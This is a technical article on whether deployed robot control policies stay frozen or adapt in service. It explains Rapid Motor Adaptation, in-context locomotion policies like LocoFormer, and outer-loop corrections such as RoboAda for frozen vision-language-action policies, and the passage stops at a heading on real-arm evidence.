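# Online adaptation versus frozen policies in deployed robots

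## What it means for a robot to be frozen, to adapt or to learn

A control policy is the function that turns a robot's observations into commands for its motors. The observations are camera images, joint angles, contact forces and, on some robots, a written instruction. The commands are usually the next joint positions. For decades engineers wrote this function by hand, starting from a mathematical model of the robot. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) write in *Foundation Models in Robotics* that this approach is efficient in structured, predictable settings but requires reprogramming when the task changes.

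Many newer robots run a neural network instead. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. During training, a computer runs the network on recorded demonstrations, or through simulated trial and error, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network produces better commands. The largest such networks are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions and often have billions of weights.

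Deployment is the point at which a trained policy starts making decisions in its real operating environment, and training usually stops there. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reports that most humanoid robots run policies trained beforehand and then frozen. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this practice "train-then-fix". A frozen policy is one whose weights stay the same while the robot is in service, until somebody installs a new version. Only the weights are frozen, so the robot still moves differently when its camera image differs, and its behavior may change from one day to the next for reasons explained below.

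### How service departs from training

Training shapes a network's output for conditions like those in the training data. In other conditions, the network still outputs a command, but one that was never tested in training. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it encounters once deployed.

Wear is the least visible source of change. Even when an industrial arm repeats one task all day, its joints degrade and, as Behdin and colleagues point out, its accuracy drifts. This happens partly because of how commands become movements. According to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, nearly all policies trained from demonstrations output a target position some 5 to 50 times a second. A faster servo loop, running at up to 1,000 cycles a second, converts the gap between target and actual position into motor torque by fixed multipliers.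 The policy doesn't control that conversion, so when a gearbox stiffens, the same target produces a different motion. Behdin and colleagues also simulated a pendulum with a rusting joint, in which a fixed policy fails as friction accumulates while one that continues to learn maintains its performance. The simulation is a simple one made to illustrate their case, but its mechanism is realistic.

The objects a robot handles change faster than its joints do. According to *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), robots encounter unfamiliar items, new layouts, different preferences, and rare failures that no demonstration covered as they spread through homes and shops. A camera can show some of these differences but not others, such as the weight of a closed box. *RoboAda* (2026) focuses on how frozen policies succeed less often when hidden physical properties like this change.

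A new user can change what the right action is, even if the room and the robot stay the same. If one household wants the cups upside down, the robot's joint sensors can't detect that, so somebody has to tell the robot or correct it. Changed surroundings, such as a new floor, winter light or a moved table, are the most obvious way for a policy to end up outside its training conditions, but this can also happen when the surroundings stay the same. *SOP* (2026), which describes a training system from the robot maker AgiBot, notes that small execution errors compound over a long task. A slightly poor grasp leaves the object at a slightly odd angle, the next command starts from there, and after a minute the robot may be in a position that no demonstration contained.

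Nguyen and colleagues list two more drivers, outdated knowledge and rising demands on what a robot should be able to do. These fit less well. A robot can fail to meet new demands, for example, while doing its original job as well as ever.

### Five arrangements and four questions

A little notation separates the possible responses. Let h stand for the recent history, meaning the observations and commands up to now, and θ for the weights. A frozen policy is then

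a = π_θ(h)

where a is the action. Online learning, meaning lasting updates from experience gathered in service, adds a second rule:

θ' = U(θ, h)

U is any procedure that computes new weights from old weights and experience. It can use a much longer history than the policy does. For example, U might use days of logs while the policy uses only the last second of joint readings.

The simplest case is a fixed policy without memory. Here h is only the latest observation, so the same observation always produces the same response, or the same distribution of responses if the policy is partly random.

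A robot can instead keep its weights θ fixed and estimate its conditions as it runs. Part of the network computes a summary z from the recent history, and the rest computes the action from the current observation and z. Since z is a function of h, the whole policy still has the form π_θ(h).

Another option is to adjust a few parameters during deployment and keep the large network frozen. *Warp* (2026) places a small trainable adapter on the output of a frozen policy, so that the action becomes T_φ(π_θ(h), c), where c is the information available at that moment and only φ changes. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reports a related method on a humanoid robot that had to put a screwdriver in a plate. The frozen three-billion-weight VLA policy often reached for the thin shaft instead of the handle and succeeded in 2 of 10 trials.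 The success rate rose when a small controller, trained on the robot, steered the same frozen network. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of the frozen policy alone is wide, from about 6% to 51%.

Estimating conditions and adjusting a small correction both count as test-time adaptation, since the policy's own weights don't change. A robot that changes its policy's weights or stores new skills is doing online learning, which is also on-device learning if the robot's own hardware does the computing. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) gives an example for robots whose hardware degrades far from any workshop. The method updates the part of a learned model that predicts how the robot will move, then retrains the policy inside the corrected model. It also cuts the model's learning rate tenfold to limit catastrophic forgetting,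 the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new ones. Learning that continues throughout the robot's service life and is meant to keep its old skills is called lifelong or continual learning.

The last case is central retraining and re-release. In a central update, the robots send their logs to a trainer elsewhere, which computes new weights and sends each robot a copy. If the trainer pools experience from many robots into one shared policy, this is called fleet learning. The update is still θ' = U(θ, h), but h now comes from N machines.

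In practice, these arrangements differ in what changes, where the computation happens, whether the change survives a restart, and who approves it before it takes effect.

| Arrangement | What changes | Where computed | Survives a restart? | Who approves it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy without memory | Nothing | Nowhere | Nothing to lose | The maker, once, at release |
| Fixed weights, online estimation | An estimate or memory of recent events | On the robot, while it acts | Normally not | The maker approves the estimator; nobody approves each estimate |
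| A few parameters adjusted in service | A small correction | Usually on the robot | Only if the software saves it | Nobody, value by value; the maker can set limits beforehand |
| Weights or skills learned on the robot | The policy itself, or its store of skills | On the robot | Normally yes | Nobody, unless the maker adds a test |
| Central retraining and re-release | Some or all of the weights | Away from the robot | Yes | Whoever signs off the release |

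The test in the fourth row is an update gate, a check that a changed policy must pass before it may control the robot.

The kind of change a robot makes does not determine whether that change survives a restart. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of fixed-weight adaptation, emphasizes that where a change is stored and how long it is kept are independent. A robot can write its memory to disk and keep it for a year without any training. It can also alter some weights during a task and discard the changes at the end.

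### One arm, two kilograms too many

Suppose a robot arm trained on loads of up to 3 kg, all of which it holds without visible sag, must lift a 5 kg box. If the forearm is level and the gripper is half a metre from the joint, the extra 2 kg adds a torque of 2 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 9.8 newton metres. If the servo acts like a spring with a stiffness of 200 newton metres per radian, the joint settles 0.049 radians below its target and the gripper hangs about 2.5 cm too low, which is enough to catch the edge of a shelf.

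With a fixed policy without memory, the sag appears in the next joint reading, but training has already determined the response to that reading, which may not correct the sag. A policy that outputs absolute positions may well repeat the same target, leaving the arm 2.5 cm low on every such lift. A policy that outputs small steps from the arm's present position can do worse. A 1 cm step stretches the imaginary spring by only 0.02 radians, which produces 4 newton metres of torque when 9.8 are needed, so the arm sinks.

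Online estimation uses the gap between commanded and measured angle over the last fraction of a second. Here the gap implies a heavier load, which shifts the network's internal summary and raises the target angle by about 0.049 radians. This works well if training included enough different loads for the network to learn how the gap relates to load. In this case the load is outside the training range, so the relation has to hold beyond the data, which it sometimes does. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) tested a walking policy in simulation with twice the range of physical variation used in training, and the policy still improved over several seconds of experience. After a restart the arm has no estimate, so it sags briefly while it forms a new one.

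Adjusting a parameter can be as simple as adding an offset b to every target. After each short interval, the software measures the remaining error e and sets b to b + ηe, where η is a small fraction. If the arm settles between adjustments, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − η each time. With η at 0.1 and ten adjustments a second, the sag falls from 2.5 cm to about 2.5 mm in a little over two seconds. Control engineers call this integral action and have used it for generations, and many servos already include it. When the arm puts the box down, the offset remains, so the empty gripper sits 2.5 cm too high until further adjustments remove it. If the software saves b overnight, the first lift the next morning starts with the previous day's offset.

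Learning on the robot would require a series of attempts, a score for each, and repeated changes to θ until heavy lifts succeed. These changes persist, and they may also unintentionally alter how the arm handles a 1 kg box. Changing θ cannot supply information that the observations lack. If heavy and light boxes look identical, a policy without memory cannot tell them apart before the lift begins, so training will settle on a compromise that suits neither.

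Under central retraining the failed lifts go into a log, the maker adds 5 kg boxes to the training set, trains and tests a new version, and sends it out. Every arm of that model then lifts 5 kg, including arms that will never meet such a box. Until the release arrives, this one goes on hitting the shelf. (If the motor cannot deliver the extra torque, none of the five arrangements helps.)

### Two timescales and three criteria

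Nguyen and colleagues formally distinguish between a robot changing itself and merely acting. They describe a deployed humanoid by its policy, perception, memory, planning workflow, and the software's model of the robot's body. The robot acts in a fast loop, which runs over milliseconds to seconds and leaves all five components fixed. In a slow loop, which runs over hours to months, accumulated experience changes one or more of them.

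A change on the slow loop counts as self-evolution only if it meets three criteria. It must be driven by experience, which can come from the robot's own trajectories, data it generated, or human feedback. It must be persistent, a lasting change to the system and not only to its momentary behaviour. And it must be autonomous, meaning that the robot has its own mechanism for starting the exploration, reflection or reconfiguration. The estimate that helped the arm lift its box is not persistent, and retraining ordered by an engineer is not autonomous. The saved offset b seems to meet all three criteria, since calibration belongs to the body component, though few people would say that an arm has evolved because it stored one number.

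The autonomy criterion is the weakest of the three in use. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish active self-evolution, which the robot starts, from passive self-evolution, which only outside data and control trigger. They classify eight of their nine self-learning entries as passive, so applying the criterion strictly would exclude much of what the survey covers.

### Where the line blurs

A network with fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure, an idea that two papers from 2016 made familiar. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, on many different tasks. They let that state persist from one attempt to the next. Slow training set the weights, and the network then learned each new task quickly by updating its internal state. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) states that, after enough training,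 learning can occur within a task "even if the weights are held constant".

Liu and colleagues applied this to real legged robots. Their policy can draw on up to 896 time steps of history, or about 18 seconds, whereas earlier walking policies used a few hundred milliseconds. They ran it on a two-legged robot with no ankle motors, without giving the network a description of that body. The robot fell on the first trial, but the record of the fall stayed in the network's memory, and by the third trial the robot walked stably and withstood pushes. In another test they cut off a robot's lower legs. It stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to move forward by swinging its thighs farther. An observer would call this learning, but the policy is frozen in the sense that its weights do not change. Since the memory holds at most 18 seconds, the robot would presumably have to fall again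 after a restart.

If such a system has a lasting memory, even the restart test can't separate the two. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) includes a comparison system with a frozen policy and a saved memory that changes over 100 simulated trials. On one task it succeeded 61% of the time during those trials, but only 6% in a later evaluation that began with the final saved memory. The evaluation also used new starting positions, and each method had a single run per task, so the drop can't all be attributed to the memory. But performance was already poor by the hundredth trial even though no weights had changed since training, so certifying that the weights were unchanged would have given little information about this robot's behaviour.

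Frequent central updates also make the distinction between frozen and learning robots less clear. In *SOP*, a cloud computer trains on experience that the robots stream to it and publishes new weights at short intervals. Each robot fetches them in seconds to tens of seconds and switches over at a safe point, such as between two attempts at a task. Wang and colleagues sent new weights to sixteen robots after every 50 training steps during four-hour sessions. Transfer this fast makes it technically possible to release a new version every few minutes, far more often than the slow loop, which takes hours to months. A person standing beside the robot would find it hard to distinguish such updates from learning on board.

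Behdin and colleagues reach the same point by defining a learning rule as any map from an agent's history to a choice of policy. Periodic retraining fits this definition. Performance decays until somebody notices and a better policy takes over, which produces a sawtooth when plotted over time. They argue that many deployed policies should keep learning, but they accept retraining as a legitimate rule too. On their account, retraining differs from continual learning in who decides when and how to update. Human experts usually decide, but if the system itself triggers the retraining, they are willing to call that continual adaptation too. They are more cautious about long memories. Sustained learning needs exploration and a way to trace results to earlier actions, and they leave open whether a limited context window can support both.

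Their criterion does not depend on where the computing happens, and it matters for approval. A maker that retrains every quarter has time to test each version and a person to sign for it. In the published training loops of *SOP* and of Wang and colleagues, the learner updates the weights and the robots load them without either step. People supervised the robots in both experiments and could take over when one was going wrong, but only after the new weights were in use.

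## Rapid Motor Adaptation: a fixed network that estimates its surroundings

A legged robot that steps onto oil has a fraction of a second to respond, which is too short to wait for new network weights from a server or to compute them on board. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) therefore does all of its learning beforehand, in simulation. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, demonstrated it on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. On the robot, the network weights stay fixed while the extrinsics vector changes. This list of eight numbers summarises load, friction and other conditions that affect movement.

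### Training with values only a simulator has

Domain randomisation means training a policy in simulation while randomly varying the physical conditions, so that real conditions are likely to fall within the range. Kumar and colleagues varied the payload from 0 to 6 kg, the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5 (rubber on concrete is about 1) and the motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal, all on uneven ground. The simulator had a 0.4% chance of redrawing these values at each step, so at 100 steps a second they changed about every 2.5 seconds.

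Randomisation alone has a cost. A policy that receives only its current joint readings has to find one way of walking that survives the whole range, so it walks on dry concrete as carefully as it would on ice with a heavy load. RMA avoids this by telling the policy, during training, what the conditions are. Such values are called privileged information, since the simulator has them and the real robot does not. There are 17 of them: three for the payload's mass and position, twelve for the strength of each motor, one for friction and one for the height of the ground under the feet. Together they form the vector e. An encoder network μ compresses e into the eight-number extrinsics vector z, and the base policy π uses z to choose an action:

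z_t = μ(e_t)

a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t)

Here x_t is the robot's current state, 30 numbers: twelve joint angles, twelve joint velocities, the roll and pitch of the body, and whether each of the four feet is touching the ground. The action a_t consists of twelve target joint angles.

Both networks train together by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward grows with forward speed up to 0.35 metres a second and shrinks with jerky movement, wasted work and hard footfalls. When the full penalties applied from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still, so the team phased them in. Because the same reward trains both networks, z comes to encode what helps the policy act well and can omit the rest. For example, a heavy load and weak motors both make the legs sag, and if the right response to both is the same, z does not have to distinguish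 between them.

This stage took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor and covered 1.2 billion steps, or roughly 139 days of walking. Based on its layer sizes, the resulting policy has tens of thousands of weights, which is tiny by current standards.

### Estimating z from half a second of movement

On the real robot nobody can supply e, so the encoder is useless there. But the gap between commanded and actual joint movement carries information about the conditions, as it did for the sagging arm in the previous section. A second network, the adaptation module φ, estimates z from the last 50 states and actions, which span 0.5 seconds:

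ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−50}, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−50}, …, a_{t−1})

The hat marks an estimate. The module also trains in simulation, where the true z is available for comparison, and training minimises the squared error between the two vectors:

L = ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖²

Kumar and colleagues collected the module's training data by running the base policy on the module's own estimates of z from the very beginning, when its weights were random and its output meaningless. The simulator paired each stumbling half second with the correct z, the module trained on those pairs, and the cycle repeated 1,000 times, taking about three hours in total. If the policy had used the true z during data collection, it would have walked well, and the module would have trained only on good walking. On the real robot, a slightly wrong estimate would then make the robot stumble, producing a history unlike anything in the training data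 and making the next estimate worse.

On the A1, the two networks run in parallel. The policy issues commands 100 times a second, while the module updates its estimate only about 10 times a second, so about ten commands in a row use the same ẑ. The A1's small computer could not process a 50-step history any faster. A single network that took the history directly would have been limited to 10 commands a second, and in simulation the robot also walked badly under such a network.

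### How much the estimate is worth

Kumar and colleagues tested six controllers in simulation, under a slightly wider range of conditions than in training (payloads up to 7 kg, friction from 0.04 to 6). The conditions also changed more often than in training, about once a second. Each result is an average over three separately trained policies, with 1,000 episodes per policy.

| Controller | Information about conditions | Success |
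|---|---|---|
| Base policy with the true z | Exact, from the simulator | 76.2% |
| Full RMA | z estimated from the last 0.5 s | 73.5% |
| Policy trained only to be robust | None | 62.4% |
| Explicit parameter estimation | Estimates of the 17 physical values | 56.5% |
| RMA without the adaptation module | No running estimate | 52.1% |
| Search for z through trial runs | A z fitted to 40,000 steps of experience | 41.7% |

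The estimate raises the success rate by about 11 percentage points over domain randomisation alone, and perfect knowledge of z adds less than 3 more. Even then, the robot fails in nearly a quarter of episodes, so most of RMA's remaining failures in this test have little to do with the estimator.

In the lower half of the table, estimating the physical values explicitly did worse than having no information at all. Kumar and colleagues conclude that recovering all 17 values is difficult and unnecessary, since different combinations can produce the same movement. The base policy without its module also did worse than the robust policy, presumably because it relied on an input that was no longer informative. The bottom row shows an earlier method that tries values of z on the robot and keeps the ones that work. It needs minutes of experience, and here the conditions changed long before it finished.

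### Oil, stairs and a 12 kg load

For the oil test, the team poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. In the run they describe in detail, the robot walks normally for about two seconds and then starts to slip. Its feet no longer respond to commands as they would on dry ground, and this mismatch enters the module's 50-step history. At the next update, the first and fifth components of ẑ shift. The policy receives the new vector with the current joint readings and changes its target angles. The knee torques settle somewhat higher, the rhythm of the steps returns roughly to what it was before the slip, and the robot keeps walking.

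The two components stay shifted after the robot has recovered. By then the slip itself has left the module's half-second window, but each new half second of data from the sheet still reflects a slippery surface. Once the robot is back on dry ground, its last step on the oily sheet leaves the window after half a second, in which the robot covers about 17 cm at top speed.

When the team threw a 5 kg sandbag onto the robot's back in mid-run, the body dipped and then recovered, and this time the second and seventh components of ẑ jumped. The components have no physical units, so an engineer can tell from ẑ that something has changed but cannot read off a load in kilograms.

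The robot crossed the oil in 90% of runs and got down a flight of stairs on a hiking trail in 70%, although the simulator contained no stairs. It walked through sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. Indoors it carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. The maker advertises a payload of 5 kg, and with the controller that ships with the A1, the robot began to sag and fall at around 8 kg. With the adaptation module switched off, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward.

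These numbers rest on few trials. Each method had five runs per indoor task, cut to two if it failed badly, because falls damage the hardware. RMA stepped down from 15 cm in four runs out of five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 96%. The 90% figure on oil cannot come from five runs, which only give multiples of 20%. Kumar and colleagues do not report the number of runs on oil or on the stairs. The comparison in simulation is much stronger evidence that the adaptation module helps. The real trials mainly show that a policy trained entirely in simulation works outside it.

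### What a half-second estimate cannot do

RMA does not improve with use. A robot that crosses the same oily sheet every morning for a year will slip on the first step each time, because it keeps nothing it recorded the day before. This also makes the robot easier to test than one that learns, since the function that maps the last half second of data to the next command stays the same throughout its service.

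The training ranges are a softer limit. The friction range extended down to a coefficient of 0.05, which is extremely slippery, so the oily sheet probably fell inside it, and that trial shows the method working under the kind of conditions it had trained for. The robot's success with a 12 kg load, twice the training maximum, is encouraging, but nothing in the method guarantees it, and the training data don't show how far beyond the range the method will keep working. The 17 values limit the kinds of change covered in training as well as their size. They don't include a jammed knee or soft ground, yet the robot coped with a mattress, presumably because sinking feet resemble some mixture of conditions that the module had trained on.

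The A1 also walked without vision, so it could detect a stair only by stepping off it. Kumar and colleagues attribute some of the failures to sudden drops and to rocks that obstructed several legs at once. They named vision as the next step, and later policies have added it. *Echo in the Steps* (2026), for example, trains a humanoid robot to cross stakes and beams using the last eight frames of joint data and the last four depth images. A camera lets a robot detect a gap in the floor before reaching it, but cannot measure the weight of a load.

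### The bipedal version

RMA's base policy trains with the true z but then has to work with an estimate. This mismatch made little difference on the A1, but it became a weakness on a two-legged robot, which has less room for error. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) trained policies for Cassie, a life-sized biped. They varied a much longer list of conditions, 147 values, and again compressed them into eight numbers. The module never learned to estimate those numbers accurately, even with about two seconds of history, because joint readings don't fully reveal them.

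A-RMA adds a third stage, which freezes the adaptation module and continues training the base policy in simulation with the estimated z as its input. The estimates don't improve, but the policy learns to walk despite their errors. In simulated episodes capped at 20 seconds, mean time to a fall rose from 11.4 seconds with plain RMA to 14.0 with A-RMA, compared with 14.2 for a policy given the true z. The joints also moved more smoothly, with about a third of the jerk. These averages come from only ten episodes, so the gap between 14.0 and 14.2 means little.

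In another version, the module estimated z at the first step and then held it fixed. Mean time to a fall dropped to 7.1 seconds. This is direct evidence that the benefit comes from continual re-estimation rather than a single calibration at start-up.

The physical tests on Cassie were demonstrations in which the robot towed a wheeled load of about 40 kg, walked over foam and loose planks, and crossed a plastic sheet with water underneath. The team repeated the towing and rough-ground tests twice. The idea has since spread beyond walking, and *DexFormer* (2026) lists versions for robot arms and for hands that rotate an object between their fingers.

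### Explicit estimates and wider ranges

Explicit estimation now looks better than it did in the 2021 RMA table. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) keep the frozen policy and the separate module but have the module output physical quantities, including the mass added to the trunk and the range of motion left in each joint. The module needs 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds. In simulation, explicit and compressed versions both performed nearly as well as a policy that received the true values. The difference from the 2021 result may be due to a narrower problem than that of Kumar and colleagues. The module's training data varied only joint range and trunk mass, in 36 combinations, so it had fewer quantities to distinguish. For the real robot, they chose the explicit version because a person can check its estimates during a trial.

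The tests used a Unitree Go2, a 15.7 kg quadruped, with ten trials per condition. With a 5 kg payload, the robot succeeded in five trials, while the same policy given a fixed description of an undamaged, unloaded robot succeeded in none. With 2.5 kg, the adaptive policy succeeded in seven trials and the fixed version in three. When one front leg was restricted to 30% of its normal range, the robot used it as a crutch and succeeded in eight trials, compared with two for the fixed version. At 10% of the range, it succeeded in only three, compared with none, so the paper's claim of stable walking with a fully locked leg describes its better runs. The comparison also lacks a policy trained to be robust to these changes without estimating them, which was the strongest alternative tested against RMA in 2021.

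Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, included such a rival on a simulated 19 kg biped called TRON 1. They tested the robot with a 15 kg load and, separately, on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A policy trained on loads of up to 3 kg collapsed under the 15 kg load, completing 3% of its walking segments. A policy trained on loads of up to 20 kg scored zero in both tests. It stayed stable by walking on its knees, an extreme form of the caution that domain randomisation produces, and they counted this as failure. RMA, trained on the same wide range, completed 70% of segments with the load and 95% on the slippery ground, though with a more conservative gait than a policy made for those conditions. The 70% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 26 points, so RMA's performance with the load varied widely between runs.

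Their own method scored 97% with the load and 99% on low friction, but it does not keep the weights fixed. They collect about 30 minutes of data from the robot in the new conditions, use it to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and retrain the policy inside that model. On the real robot, the retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil, while the original policy failed every time. They did not run RMA on the hardware. Retraining suits a robot that will carry the same heavy battery for months, but it does not help one that has just stepped on oil, because the robot must first walk in the difficult conditions for half an hour to collect training data.

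*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) shortens the time adaptation takes. A Go2 with weight plates on two of its legs walks better after updating its policy on board for four minutes. Despite the title, this is online learning, since the policy's own weights change.

### Longer memory in place of a separate module

RMA needs a designer to choose which conditions to vary, pass them to an encoder and train a module to recover the encoder's output. In-context adaptation drops the last two steps. A single network, such as the LocoFormer policy from the previous section, trains on many different bodies, and what it infers about the current body stays implicit in its internal activity. Skild AI, the company that built LocoFormer, calls this in-context learning, a term borrowed from work on language models, which can pick up a task from examples in their prompt.

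The network seems to form an equivalent of z anyway. Liu and colleagues recorded the average output of one internal layer while the network controlled four different humanoids in simulation. The recordings looked alike during the first second, but by five seconds they had separated into one cluster for each robot, although the network had been given no description of the robots.

The team then tested ten simulated robots that were not in the training set, scoring each on how far it got towards a random goal, with 1 meaning that it arrived. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Specialist policies, each trained on one of the robots, averaged 0.99. A network that received each robot's exact dimensions but had a memory of only 64 steps, a little over a second, averaged 0.78. On TRON 1, which has no ankles, that network scored 0.07, while LocoFormer scored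 0.87 at first and 0.96 with practice. So on an unfamiliar body, a few seconds of experience can help more than an accurate specification. Memory length does not fully explain the difference, since an older type of recurrent network, trained in the same way as LocoFormer, reached only 0.37.

On real robots, the same weights handled changes that RMA's 17 values do not describe. When the team locked one knee of a walking Go2, the robot tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again within two to three seconds. A wheeled version switched from rolling to walking when the team locked its wheels, and went back to rolling when they released them. Another robot learned to walk on stilts after a few unsteady steps. Liu and colleagues give no trial counts or success rates for these tests, so the results show that such recoveries are possible but not how often they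 happen.

One drawback of the longer memory is slower adaptation. Two or three seconds is several times longer than RMA's half-second window, and an unstable robot may fall in that time. Li and colleagues argue for short histories and explicit targets on these grounds. In their simulations, an end-to-end policy of the LocoFormer type generally did worse than their own on joint limits and added mass. The test covered only those two kinds of change, which their module was built to estimate. It did not include stilts or missing legs, for which a module with a fixed list of outputs has no corresponding output.

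The other drawback is the amount of computing needed before deployment. LocoFormer trained on about 100,000 randomly generated robots and used 500 times as much computing as a policy for a single robot. That is little computing per robot, but a lot for a maker that sells only one design.

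## RoboAda and Warp: correcting a frozen manipulation policy from outside

The A1's walking policy was so small that its designers could build adaptation into it from the start. A VLA policy for a robot arm can be a hundred thousand times larger, and its users usually begin with weights someone else trained. Several groups therefore keep the policy frozen and correct its commands before they reach the motors.

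### How a VLA policy produces actions

π0, a VLA policy that appears in several of the experiments below, has 3.24 billion weights. Most of them belong to a pretrained vision-language network, which processes the camera images and the written instruction. A smaller network of 300 million weights, the action expert, takes the result together with the arm's current position. It starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a list of future commands, known as an action chunk. In the simulated set-up of Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, a chunk holds 50 commands, and the robot executes the first five before the policy plans again.

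Chunks make up for the network's slowness. Computing a chunk takes about 80 milliseconds on a 48-gigabyte graphics card, while the arm needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. A chunk of five commands lasts 250 milliseconds, so the computer can keep up. But the arm moves for that quarter of a second on a plan based on an old image. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) calls this an open-loop blind spot, in which errors accumulate from stale actions.

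The policy also has no estimate of the body's current condition. π0 receives the arm's present position but no record of how its earlier commands turned out, so it cannot distinguish a weak joint from a healthy one in the same position. To measure how much this can hurt performance, *APEX* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the policy with expert demonstrations, replayed in simulation through a servo controller with mismatched settings. Only 62.5% of the replays succeeded, although every plan was correct. Adding an adaptive filter between the recording and the controller cut the joint error by 41% and raised success to 81.3%.

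### RoboAda's outer loop

*RoboAda* applies the same idea to frozen policies with up to seven billion weights. It assumes that the plan is still right and that only the robot's response to commands has changed.

The frozen policy plans a chunk of commands p, and the first chunk of an episode goes out unaltered. Position sensors record how the arm moves. An inverse-dynamics model h then converts that motion into the command that the normal robot would have needed to produce it:

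ν_s = h(q_{s−1}, …, q_{s+2})

Here q is the measured state of the arm around step s. On a normal robot, ν is close to x, the command sent. If the software commands 2 cm and the arm moves 1 cm, ν is 1 cm, which suggests the arm is responding at half strength. Every step yields a pair of x and ν without a reward or a human label.

The loop fits three hypotheses to these pairs, separately for each of the arm's six directions of movement and rotation:

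ν = x (nothing has changed)

ν = ax + b (the robot scales and shifts every command)

ν = ax + b(state) (the shift depends on the situation, as when a load appears at the grasp)

Each hypothesis has to predict a new pair before the software fits it to that pair. A flexible formula always fits old data well, so only its predictions count as evidence. The weight of each hypothesis depends on its accumulated score, and old scores lose 40% of their value with every chunk.

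The loop chooses the next commands to minimise the expected squared gap between planned and actual motion across all three hypotheses. If all the weight is on a = 0.5, it sends 2p. If half the weight is still on "nothing has changed" and half is on a = 0.5, it sends 1.2p, so mixed evidence leads to a smaller correction. When a separate test detects delay, the loop skips the outdated start of each chunk.

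The developers trained h on 1,200 simulated episodes with the normal robot, randomly rescaling the commands in three quarters of the chunks to vary the movements in the data. They also trained the loop's settings, such as how quickly it discounts old data, on invented bodies that scaled commands by factors from 0.25 to 1.6. During operation, the loop estimates a, b, the noise level, the delay and the weights of the hypotheses using closed-form formulas on an ordinary processor. This adds 1 to 2% to the time per step. Because h describes the arm and not the policy, the developers used the same models for all five policies in the tests.

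RMA's estimator has to train on the variations it will later recognise. RoboAda is less free of this restriction than its paper claims, because its invented bodies cover the command gains used in the tests. RoboAda is also slower. Its estimate of *a* takes four to six chunks of 16 commands to reach the true value, or three to five seconds at LIBERO's 20 commands a second. That is usually fast enough for an arm above a table, but not for a robot slipping on oil.

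### Five policies on LIBERO

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, and this evaluation used 40 of them. Three of the five policies are VLAs. The other two, Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM, are world action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as which actions to take. Each cell gives the success rate of the frozen policy alone, then with RoboAda.

| Change | Cosmos Policy | Fast-WAM | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
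|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error in commands | 72.7 → 93.0% | 51.6 → 74.4% | 43.5 → 83.0% | 64.0 → 88.2% | 48.6 → 87.0% |
| Random noise in commands | 58.9 → 62.8% | 51.7 → 54.5% | 46.0 → 54.3% | 62.0 → 67.7% | 45.3 → 53.2% |
| One sudden push | 45.0 → 57.1% | 40.5 → 46.0% | 28.5 → 34.8% | 38.5 → 50.0% | 17.0 → 19.8% |
| Eleven hidden physical changes | 25.1 → 73.2% | 23.5 → 51.9% | 28.8 → 55.7% | 35.0 → 71.2% | 26.8 → 62.3% |
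| Joint friction and gravity errors | 38.3 → 75.3% | 25.7 → 46.8% | 38.3 → 61.3% | 45.7 → 75.7% | 33.7 → 66.3% |
| Objects 100 times heavier | 58.0 → 76.5% | 55.3 → 64.5% | 60.3 → 73.8% | 63.0 → 72.0% | 58.5 → 75.0% |

The eleven physical changes include weakened joints, a soft controller, delayed commands and a hidden 35-newton load. Average success under these changes, across the five policies, rises from 27.8% to 62.9%, based on 4,400 paired episodes per policy. The gains are large when the error is steady enough to estimate and small when it is random noise, because little learned from one chunk applies to the next.

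The hypothesis that nothing has changed matters most under noise. With only the state-dependent formula, Cosmos Policy's success under random noise fell from 58.9% to 31.2%, because the loop fitted the noise and fed it back into the commands. Under the physical changes, that formula alone did as well as the full mixture, so the mixture mainly serves to prevent harm.

When Lee and colleagues tried a cruder correction, subtracting the average error of one chunk from the commands in the next, π0's success rate in simulation fell from 41.7% to 23.6%. A likely reason is that the error depends on the movement. If an arm covers only half of each 2 cm step, it falls short by 1 cm, and adding that centimetre to the next command moves the arm even when the plan is to stop. RoboAda avoids this problem because it multiplies the command by a factor a, which leaves a command of zero unchanged.

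The developers also compared RoboAda with seven other adaptation methods on Cosmos Policy. Under the physical changes in that comparison, RoboAda succeeded in 69.6% of episodes, compared with 52.3% for the best rival and 44.8% for a version of RMA's history encoder. The size of the lead is uncertain because none of the seven methods was designed for policies that output action chunks, so the developers had to rebuild them all. On an unchanged robot, RoboAda matched the frozen policy's 95%, while the best rival dropped to 81%.

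### Evidence from real arms

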